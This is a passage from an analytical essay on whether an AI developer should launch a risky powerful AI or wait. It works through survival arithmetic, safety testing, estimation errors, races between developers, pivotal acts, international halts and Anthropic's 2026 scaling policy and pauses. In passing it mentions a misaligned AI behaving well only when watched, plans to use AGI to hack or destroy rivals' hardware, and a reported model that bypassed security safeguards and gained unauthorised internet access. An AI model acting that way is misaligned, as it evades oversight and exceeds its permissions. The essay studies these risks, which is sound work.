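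The chance to launch may also disappear before doom arrives. Another developer might launch first, or a government might seize the system. Suppose that this happens at a rate of *k* per year and leaves humanity with a chance of survival *c*. The rule becomes:

wait while *q*′/*q* > *h* + *k*(1 − *c*/*q*)

Here *h* covers only the other ways doom could happen. If losing the chance to launch leaves humanity with no hope, *c* is zero and all of *k* counts as extra danger. If *q* is 5%, *c* is 1% and *k* is 50% a year, the extra danger is equivalent to a hazard rate of 40% a year. That would reverse the decision in Gan's model with *m* at 10%, where *q* grows by 30% a year, but not in Binder's model with *g* at 10%, where *q* grows by 190% a year.

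If the rival's launch is as likely to succeed as the developer's, *c* equals *q* and the extra term disappears, so being overtaken doesn't reduce humanity's chances. If the rival's launch is more likely to succeed, the possibility of coming second is a reason to wait. A developer who wants to launch early because a rival might do so has to show that the rival's launch would be less likely to succeed, and developers are poor judges of that. Anthropic's leaders, as Coxon describes them, assume that *c* is lower than *q*.

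Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about races between developers who want to win. In his model, a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser equally, so its size does not affect whether a developer prefers to go first or second. Coming second is worth almost nothing even when the winner's AI is safe, so developers deploy early however terrible the catastrophe would be. This may well describe how companies and states behave, but it does not justify early deployment by a developer who cares only whether humanity survives, because that developer has no reason to mind if someone else succeeds.

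The urgency of the race may depend on how quickly rivals can see each other stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose profits grow as they advance a dangerous technology. Much like Binder's developer, each firm compares the proportional growth in its profits with the hazard rate, but here the danger comes from advancing and ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can be the best response to a rival who does the same. A developer who treats *k* as fixed may be overlooking that better monitoring or an agreed halt could reduce the danger.

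### Would the developer obey a failed test?

Waiting can also help by giving the developer time to find out whether a particular AI is safe. Suppose 5% of the systems a developer might have built are safe. Launching a safe one saves humanity, and launching an unsafe one kills everyone. A test passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones.

Of 1,000 such systems, 50 are safe, and 45 of those pass. The other 950 are unsafe, and 190 of those pass. A system that passes therefore has a 45/235, or 19%, chance of being safe, compared with 5/765, or about 0.65%, for one that fails. The test is quite informative, since systems that pass are almost thirty times as likely to be safe as systems that fail.

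Even so, a developer who has no later chance to launch should hold back after a failed test only if the chance of survival by default, *s*, is above about 0.65%. If *s* is 1%, launching only after a pass saves about 53 worlds in 1,000, compared with 50 if the developer launches regardless of the result. If *s* is 0.1%, launching only after a pass saves only about 46, because some safe AIs fail the test and default survival is too rare to make up for not launching them. In that case, a developer who maximizes survival would launch an AI even after it failed its safety test.

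If *s*, the chance of survival by default, is above 19%, waiting is better than launching even a system that has passed the test. The test can therefore change a sensible developer's decision only when *s* is between the lower figure and 19%. When *s* is 10%, for instance, launching without a test would save 50 worlds, never launching would save 100, and launching only after a pass would save about 122.

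The result of a worse test matters for a much narrower range of *s*. If 80% of unsafe systems pass, perhaps because a misaligned AI has learned to behave well when watched, a pass raises the chance of safety only to 5.6% and a failure lowers it to 2.6%. A developer who thinks *s* is 1% should then ignore the result.

Bostrom points out that the value of safety testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change what they do. The arithmetic shows that even a developer with no greed or vanity may be unwilling, simply because they are pessimistic enough about what will happen if they don't launch.

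If the developer can rebuild the system and try again, it once more has reason to obey a failed test. Suppose rebuilding took a year, the new system had only a 2% chance of being safe, and there was a 30% chance of doom in the meantime. Humanity's chance of survival would be 1.4%, more than twice its chance if the developer launched the failed system. To justify overriding a failed test, a developer would therefore have to believe that the chance of surviving by default was almost zero and that a year of repairs would achieve almost nothing.

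## How small an error reverses the conclusion?

So far, the developer has had a single figure each for *s* and *q*. Real developers would be unsure of both, and averaging over their uncertainty can reverse the decision even if they remain fairly confident that doom is coming.

In an invented example, a developer is unsure which of two worlds we live in. In the pessimist's world, humanity has a 1% chance of survival if the developer waits and a 4% chance if the developer launches. In a milder world, where the pessimists have overestimated the danger, the chances are 60% with waiting and 40% with launching. As before, waiting means never launching.

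If the developer thinks the milder world is 10% likely to be the real one, then 100 of 1,000 possible worlds are mild and 900 are the pessimist's. Launching saves 40 of the mild worlds and 36 of the pessimist's, or 7.6% of the total. Waiting saves 60 and 9, or 6.9%, so the developer should launch. If the milder world is instead 20% likely, launching saves 80 mild worlds and 32 of the pessimist's (11.2%), while waiting saves 120 and 8 (12.8%), so the developer should wait. The two options are equally good when the milder world is about 13% likely.

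It is this low because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. A developer who launches in the milder world throws away 20 percentage points of survival. One who waits in the pessimist's world throws away only 3, because there was so little to gain. So:

break-even credence in the milder world = 3 / (3 + 20) = 13%

The doctors' threshold rule applies here too, with the pessimist's world in place of the disease. The developer should launch only if at least 87% sure of being in that world. Someone who is 80% sure that humanity has a 1% chance of survival should still wait, even though most people would consider that person an extreme pessimist.

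The decision looks even more sensitive when stated in terms of the overall probability of doom. If the developer puts the chance of default survival at 5%, which corresponds to about 7% credence in the milder world, launching gives a 6.4% chance of survival and waiting gives 5%. If the developer puts default survival at 9%, waiting is very narrowly better. Lowering the estimated chance of doom from 95% to 91% therefore reverses the decision.

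The table shows how the break-even credence changes with the launch's chance of success. Waiting still has a 1% chance of success in the pessimist's world and a 60% chance in the milder one.

| Launch's chance in the pessimist's world | Break-even if launching gives 20% in the milder world | Break-even if it gives 40% | Break-even if it gives 55% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 4% | 7.0% | 13% | 38% |
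| 10% | 18% | 31% | 64% |

People who are pessimistic for the usual reasons probably belong in the top row, because those reasons also make the launch less likely to succeed. If the launch has a 2% chance of success in the pessimist's world and a 40% chance in the milder one, the developer needs to be more than 95% sure of being in the pessimist's world for launching to be the better choice.

### An estimate is only as good as its argument

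How much credence the milder world deserves depends largely on how likely the case for doom is to contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, study the mirror image of this problem, in which experts calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

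P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster at less than 1 in 10^40. The chance of a mistake in the physics behind that estimate is far greater.

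Ord and colleagues point out that allowing for error also lowers extremely high estimates, and near-certain doom is one of these. Suppose someone has an argument that *s* is 0.01%, the figure that follows from Yampolskiy's estimate if it describes the default. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and humanity would then have a 60% chance of surviving, *s* rises to about 3%, which is 300 times higher.

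The launch's chances also rise, from 4% to 5.8% in the example, so this developer should still launch. But a more extreme conclusion does little to justify launching. If *s* in the pessimist's world falls from 1% to 0.01%, the break-even credence rises only from 13% to 17%, and it would still be 17% if *s* were zero. Pessimists who want to justify a launch would do better to make their argument more reliable.

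Retraction rates give some evidence of how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in every 1,000 papers in a medical database would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Even the top of that range, 1%, is well below 13%, so retraction rates alone don't show that the developer should wait. Arguments about machines that don't exist yet are presumably wrong more often than medical papers, but no database records how often.

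A mistake can lie in the calculation, the model or the theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because of a model error. The designers understood the underlying theory but left out an important lithium reaction. Lord Kelvin's error was in the theory. He put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating.

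The case for doom involves little calculation, so its weak points are more likely to be in the theory or the model. The claim that almost every plan for a very hard goal would kill everyone may be false, or it may be true of plans in general but a bad description of the plans that trained AI systems make.

Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. The safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, relied on an analysis with about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far higher than its own risk estimate of less than two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been alive to observe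 the alternative.

Several independent arguments are safer than one. If either of two arguments would be enough to establish the pessimist's world, each could have a 36% chance of being wrong, and the chance that both were wrong would still be only 13%. Pessimists offer many arguments, but most share the premise that developers can't control what a powerful AI wants. A discovery that overturned this premise would weaken most of the arguments at once.

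### The best-looking of ten plans

Errors in *q* are more likely to make the launch look too good than too bad, because a developer launches the plan that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of several is usually too high, because a plan can rank first either by being good or by being overestimated.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that if we choose the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate is on average at least as high as the plan's true value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan. The estimate for the truly best plan is right on average, and the chosen plan can't be better than that plan.

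The size of the effect depends on how many plans there are and how noisy the estimates are. If ten plans are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. For small probabilities, it makes sense to measure errors in the natural logarithm of the odds of survival, where an error of one unit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. If a plan's true chance of success is 1%, an assessor whose errors have a standard deviation of one unit would put it between about 0.4% and 2.7% two thirds of the time, which would be impressive accuracy for a plan nobody has tried.

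With ten equally poor plans and errors of this size, the best-looking plan's odds of success appear to be about 4.7 times (*e*^1.54) their true value. If all ten plans really have a 1% chance, the best-looking one appears to have about a 4.5% chance.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan, in log odds | How much better it looks in odds | How a 1% plan looks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
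| 1 | 0 | 1 time | 1% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 times | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.3 times | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2 times | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.7 times | 4.5% |

In the pessimist's world, the launch supposedly has a 4% chance of success and waiting has 1%. A developer who assessed ten plans, each with the same 1% chance as waiting, would more often than not find one that seemed to have at least a 4% chance. The launch's entire advantage could therefore be an error in the estimate.

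The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others, because the best plan is then more likely to rank first. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper understated this figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed it out.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all ten plans rely on the same alignment method, a developer who overrates the method overrates every plan, and choosing the best-looking one adds little to the overestimate. Plans from rival companies probably share fewer errors. The curse also arises when ten companies independently assess one plan and any of them can carry it out, because the company with the highest estimate is the most likely to launch.

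Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior judgement of how good such plans usually are. Suppose launch plans typically have a 1% chance of success, and that their true quality varies about as much as the assessor's errors do, by one unit of log odds. The developer should move only halfway, in log odds, from the typical value to the new estimate. A plan estimated to have a 4% chance should therefore count as having about 2%. If its chance in the milder world stays at 40%, the break-even credence falls from 13% to under 5%.

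Ben-Haim asks where these prior probabilities are supposed to come from, and a launch has no track record. He considers an alternative in which people set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that can withstand the largest error before falling short of it. Under this rule, a developer who would settle for a 5% chance of survival should launch, because launching reaches 5% if the milder world is at least 2.8% likely, while waiting requires that world to be at least 6.8% likely. A developer who insists on 10% should wait, because waiting requires a likelihood of 15.3% and launching requires 16.7%. The developer doesn't need a prior to use this rule but does have to justify the chosen minimum.

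### Multiplying the steps

Most estimates of *q* come from breaking a plan into steps. An AI might have to be powerful enough to stop other developers, obey instructions, carry out the task without killing everyone, and prevent anyone from undoing its work. Humanity would then have to use the extra time well. If each of these five steps has a 60% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the plan has a 7.8% chance. Lowering the chance for each step to 50% reduces the plan's chance to 3.1%.

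If the chance of surviving by waiting is 5%, the developer should launch in the first case and wait in the second. The break-even point is about a 55% chance of success at each step. Few people could say with any confidence whether an untested AI has a 60% or a 50% chance of obeying an instruction it has never received, and a developer who slightly overestimates the chance at every step will greatly overestimate the chance that the whole plan works.

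People have argued about the same kind of multiplication in estimates of doom. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out the calculation in his reply. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents and, if somebody does, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, the blogger gave a 70% chance that researchers find better methods in time. If they don't, the blogger gave a 60% chance that people see the danger and shut the AI down, and otherwise a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances of things going wrong gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

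The chance of this kind of doom is 7.2% if every reassuring figure is ten points too high, and 0.7% if every one is ten points too low. Despite that tenfold range, the chance of avoiding it stays above 92%, so nobody who accepts roughly these figures should consider a long shot. Small errors are more dangerous to someone who multiplies probabilities and gets a very low chance of survival, because a long shot has to beat that chance.

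Harms accuses the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy, a name Yudkowsky coined about ten years ago. People who commit this fallacy don't change their minds enough after imagining that an early stage has gone a certain way, overlook other routes to the same result, and give each stage a middling probability, so that adding stages can make anything look unlikely. Harms parodies the method by asking whether humanity would survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A 99% chance of surviving any one year sounds modest, but it implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century.

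He also finds double counting, because Bentham's Bulldog still lists training an AI's drives through reinforcement as a reason for hope at the stage where ordinary training has already failed. The five stages also leave out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an obedient AI or gradually losing control to AI systems that outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog had replied in advance that each of his probabilities already assumed the other safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He did consider misuse, but as a separate risk of about 8%.

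The pessimists' claim that survival needs a long chain of successes is open to the same objection. Suppose survival takes five steps, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if alignment is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. The average chance per step is 60%, and multiplying the five averages gives 7.8%. The correct figure is about 30%, because all five steps succeed 59% of the time if alignment is easy and almost never if it is hard. Success at the first step is evidence that alignment is easy, so it should raise the estimates for the others. This mistake can make either waiting or launching look worse than it is, depending on which one the developer breaks into steps.

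Harms himself is very pessimistic, but he thinks a non-expert who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as pessimistic as its authors has probably made an error, since their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. By that standard, reading the book isn't enough to justify being 87% sure that one lives in the pessimist's world.

### Survival chances nobody noticed

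A developer can also go wrong by leaving whole possibilities out of the estimate. This was the main objection to Ladish's advice to play to one's outs, the unlikely draws that could still win a losing card game. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman pointed out that Magic players know their outs, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A planner who concentrates on the outs they can think of may eliminate many others without noticing.

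Collman thinks this mistake is easy to make because it doesn't have to be deliberate. A drastic plan may look rational to a planner who assumes there is no other way to survive and doesn't ask whether somebody else has found one or will find one later. If a developer adds up the known routes to survival and gets a 1% chance, a launch with a 4% chance of success looks attractive, even though failure would be fatal. But if the overlooked routes add more than 3 percentage points and the launch would close them off, the developer should wait.

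Another commenter worried about several people committing to different drastic plans, each harmful if its assumptions were false. If ten groups in the milder world each destroyed a tenth of humanity's remaining chance of survival, that chance would fall from 60% to 21%, even though each group might consider its own damage tolerable.

Ladish accepted that outs are very hard to find and said he didn't currently know of any. He still expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people will have found outs and played to them. He thought having too few good plans was a bigger problem than having too many dangerous ones, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail.

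One reader answered that devising a plan that does enormous damage is much easier than devising one that solves the problem, so a few people with dangerous plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but took some comfort in how people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. This is less reassuring when the person with the plan runs a competent AI company, which could be better at carrying it out.

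Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, made a similar objection to drastic schemes in a separate 2022 exchange. In *All of rank-biserial's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous commenter rank-biserial had suggested ways to gain time, including indefinitely halting the supply of computer chips, and then admitted having no reliable sense of probabilities below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that unethical plans that are almost certain to fail don't save the worlds that survive, and that people who assume they must gain something by abandoning their ethics only damage those worlds. In the two-world example, they would lose the 20 points in the milder world without gaining the 3 points in the pessimist's.

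### What a defender of the launch can say

Someone who defends the launch can fairly point out that correcting an error could also strengthen the case for launching. The pessimist may have set *s* too high by being too hopeful about waiting. But *s* can't fall below zero, so correcting that error would add at most 1 point to the launch's advantage in the pessimist's world.

A better reply is that the pessimist may also have underestimated the launch's chance of success. If there is a 10% chance that the plan would succeed 40% of the time even in the pessimist's world, its average chance there rises from 4% to 7.6%, and the break-even credence rises from 13% to 25%. But the defender would need some reason to expect an underestimate, because choosing the best-looking plan makes an overestimate more likely.

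A pessimist may also have allowed for mistakes already. If their argument implies that *s* is 0.1%, and they raise it to 1% because the argument might be wrong, a critic who raises it again for the same reason is double counting. A critic can avoid this by asking whether the pessimist's figure is what the argument implies or what they believe after doubting the argument. Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed.

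Optimists should doubt their arguments too, but doubt is less likely to change what they do. An optimist who starts out certain of the milder world would have to become 87% sure of the pessimist's world before launching, while a pessimist who starts out equally certain needs to give the milder world only a 13% chance to switch to waiting.

A defender might also object that anyone can invent a world in which a plan does harm. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. Because there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. A launch is different because there is an obvious way it could kill everyone in a world that would otherwise have been fine.

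Whether a milder world favours the launch, however, might depend on why it is milder. If alignment is easier than the pessimists think, the launched AI is more likely to be aligned. If governments will agree to a halt, the launch is no safer than before and destroys a good chance of survival. Suppose the two kinds of milder world are equally likely and waiting gives a 60% chance of survival in both, but launching gives 75% where alignment is easy and 5% where governments are about to act. Launching still averages 40%, which is worse than waiting.

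The break-even credence depends heavily on which kind of milder world is the alternative to the pessimist's. If the only alternative were a world with easy alignment, launching would be better in both worlds and no amount of doubt would reverse the decision. If the only alternative were a coming halt, just over 5% credence in it would make waiting better. A developer therefore needs to know why the pessimists might be wrong as well as how likely that is.

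The last reply is that one must act on some estimate, however bad. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, makes this point about risk management in general. The probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but people who can't avoid a choice have to work with them, and doing nothing is one of the options. A developer who waits because the numbers are uncertain is still guessing that waiting is better.

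A developer can often improve the estimate before acting on it. With 10% credence in the milder world, launching gives a 7.6% chance of survival. If the developer could first find out which world was real, then launch in the pessimist's world and wait in the milder one, the chance would be 9.6%. It would therefore be worth delaying to find out unless the delay itself brought more than about a 21% chance of doom, assuming that this danger was the same in both worlds and that the launch remained available. No real investigation would settle the question completely, so the acceptable risk would be lower. Even so, a developer close to the break-even point has more to gain from learning whether the pessimists are right than from launching on the present estimate, if there is time.

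## Is default survival fixed, and are there only two options?

A developer may be able to raise or lower default survival, *s*, though we have so far assumed that developers can only estimate it. Much of the danger comes from other developers, whose behaviour depends partly on what they expect this one to do, and governments can also change the odds. The developer may therefore have better options than launching or waiting.

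### Two developers who fear each other

Suppose only two developers could launch a powerful AI, and both care only about whether humanity survives. If both wait, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. Each trusts its own methods slightly more than its rival's, so each puts the chance at 5% if it launches first and 3% if its rival does.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival launches if the developer waits. Then:

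survival if the developer waits = 0.03*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.30 − 0.27*p*

The chance of survival from waiting falls below 5% only when *p* is above 0.25/0.27, or about 93%. The threshold is this high because launching first gains only 2 percentage points if the rival was going to launch, but loses 25 if it wasn't. A developer who is 90% sure that the rival will launch should still wait, because waiting gives a 5.7% chance. Someone who puts default survival at 3% in this situation is assuming the rival will certainly launch.

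The rival is making the same calculation. If each developer is 95% sure that the other will launch, each thinks waiting gives humanity a 4.35% chance of survival and launching gives it 5%, so both hurry to launch first. Each prediction comes true only because both developers made it. If each expected the other to wait, both would wait, and humanity would have a 30% chance.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the real race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That may be true of a company that mainly wants to win, but each of the two developers here would gladly wait if they knew the other would. Game theorists call their problem a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best for everyone but is a mistake if the others don't. Credible reassurance can be enough to solve a stag hunt,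 whereas a prisoner's dilemma also needs some penalty for racing. A developer who claims to be launching only to save humanity should therefore look for ways to give and receive reassurance.

Reassurance gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Yudkowsky expected five rivals to catch up within two years. If each independently had a 41% chance of launching, there would be a 93% chance that at least one did. Real rivals' decisions aren't independent, though, because rivals watch one another and a treaty or a bad scare could stop them all at once.

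The developer's behaviour also affects *p*. If the developer waits publicly and lets outsiders inspect its work, and this lowers the chance of a rival launch from 95% to 80%, default survival rises from 4.35% to 8.4%. Waiting is then better than launching, although waiting unnoticed would have been worse.

### Can planning a launch make things worse?

Planning a launch could have the opposite effect, as the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He imagines an organisation that spends years preparing to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking their computers or destroying their hardware with tiny robots. Rivals would hear about the plan, for instance from employees who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to build AGI first.

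Critch also expects trouble inside the organisation. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries, and as it grew they would start to distrust one another. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them, which would make rash decisions hard to prevent. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AI against the company.

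In the two-developer example, suppose the rival is 70% likely to launch, which makes default survival 11.1%. The rival then learns that the developer is preparing a pivotal act, and its chance of launching rises to 95%. This lowers default survival to 4.35%, so launching, at 5%, is now better than waiting. But humanity would have had more than twice that chance if the developer had never made the plan, so 11.1% is the figure to use when deciding whether to start preparing a pivotal act.

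Critch accepts that one developer's safe AGI wouldn't protect humanity for long if other projects continued. He denies that the first developer must therefore stop the others itself. Long before it had AGI, it would probably have other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to use them.

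Several readers replied that support for pivotal acts comes from much greater pessimism about persuading global institutions to act, not from a logical mistake. One wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suggested, in line with the long-shot argument, that many supporters would admit a pivotal act will probably fail but think regulation is even less likely to work.

Yudkowsky objected that the cooperative route was too vague. Critch had sketched an "AI immune system", in which many states and companies would each help to secure the internet and install devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the global dictatorship behind it, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that measures on this scale are frightening, and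 that nobody can tell whether a proposal is less frightening until it is less vague. Critch had conceded that his example needed much more detail. He claimed that a process shared among many institutions would be safer and more practical than one developer acting alone, but not that it would succeed.

Critch's argument is stronger when there is more cooperation to lose. If the rival is already 98% likely to launch, default survival is about 3.5%, and even the most alarming plan can lower it by only half a percentage point. If the rival is 50% likely to launch, the same plan could lower default survival by 13.5 points. A pessimist can therefore agree with Critch about how rivals would react and still support the plan if the rival is already almost certain to launch.

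### The best alternative, not the worst

A developer who compares launching only with doing nothing may be comparing it with the worst alternative. Suppose doing nothing gives humanity a 1% chance of survival and launching gives 5%, but the developer could instead help to negotiate an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The attempt has a 20% chance of producing an agreement, which would give humanity a 40% chance of survival. If the attempt fails, humanity is back to 1%. So:

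survival after trying for a halt = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1% = 8.8%

Launching gives five times the chance of survival that doing nothing does, but a lower chance than pursuing talks that have an 80% chance of failing. If the developer can still launch after the talks fail, the last term becomes 0.8 × 5%, and the total chance of survival rises to 12%.

The table shows how these results change with the chance of agreement. Trying for a halt, with a launch in reserve, is at least as good as launching immediately if the risk of doom during the talks is no higher than the figure in the last column.

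| Chance of agreement | Survival if the developer tries for a halt and then waits | Survival if it tries for a halt and then launches | Highest tolerable risk of doom during the talks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 2.95% | 6.75% | 26% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 41% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 12% | 58% |
| 40% | 16.6% | 19% | 74% |

If a failed attempt to negotiate a halt would rule out a later launch, the attempt needs a just over 10% chance of agreement to be better than launching now. If the launch stays available, any chance of agreement is enough, unless the talks take too long. To reject the attempt, the developer must think a halt almost impossible, not just unlikely, or expect doom to arrive before the talks end.

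But keeping a launch in reserve may spoil the talks. Other governments and companies have little reason to trust someone who is preparing to shut them down, which is Critch's point applied to diplomacy. Attempting talks without the reserve plan gives an 8.8% chance of survival. If keeping the plan cuts the chance of agreement from 20% to 10%, the total chance of survival is 8.5%, so the developer would do better to give up the plan, even though it would be useful if the talks failed.

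The 40% chance of survival after an agreement also has to allow for cheating and collapse. A halt that restrained careful developers while reckless ones carried on in secret could be worse than no halt.

MIRI, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about the default, has chosen the third option and calls for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. Its researchers compared a halt with a US national project, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. They concluded that every option except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They can support a halt without thinking it likely, since in the example a chance of just over one in ten would be enough.

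### When will a developer promise to wait?

Under its old policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out when it will wait for its rivals and when it won't. The company's reasoning resembles the two-developer problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

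Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

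That leaves out the situation in the two-developer example, where a rival is close behind and nobody knows whether it will be careful. Anthropic could still delay in that situation under these commitments, but rivals can't count on it. If every developer adopted the same commitments, an industry that was already careful would probably stay that way, but one that wasn't would have trouble becoming careful, because a single careless competitor is enough to release all the others from their commitment to delay. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

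In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the change argues that the old promise was never as binding as it looked. The company could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. If so, the change may have made little difference to what Anthropic would have done. But a promise can reassure rivals even if its maker can withdraw it, and some of that reassurance is probably gone.

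### Have the developers slowed down?

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder notes that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, since every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone.

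Amodei signed the letter, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape its wording. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter noticeably raised his hope that humanity would survive, and so his estimate of default survival, partly because he hadn't known such a letter could attract so much support.

By September, the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace, within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). An endorsement is easy to give, but OpenAI went further that month and paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing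 human control?*

On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would delay pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November until at least January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time, but Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January. He also said only a law could secure general compliance, as UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

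Anyone who is more than 93% sure that a rival would launch now has to explain why some of the most likely rivals have chosen to slow down, in one case at an admitted cost. A defender of the launch can reasonably reply that the pauses have lasted weeks rather than years, that a company can pause training and still launch first, and that humanity needs every capable developer to hold back, not just two. US companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The pauses are therefore better evidence that *p* can change than that it is already low.

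Pausing may cost developers less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. That is weak evidence, because a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a major stock index on the same day.

The same article describes a legal obstacle to reassurance. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, the authorities might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Two developers who both wanted to wait might therefore need a government's help to promise each other that they will. President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, but there is some public support for going much further. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety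 Newsletter.

### How much would political will help?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* gives a detailed example of a third option, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A* recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. It also treats a longer stop, Plan S, as a serious option that might be even better. One reader preferred tight limits on the supply of computing power, which he thought could give 15 to 30 more years in many cases. Launching a long shot has to have a higher expected value than the best of these plans, after allowing for the chance that nobody adopts that plan.

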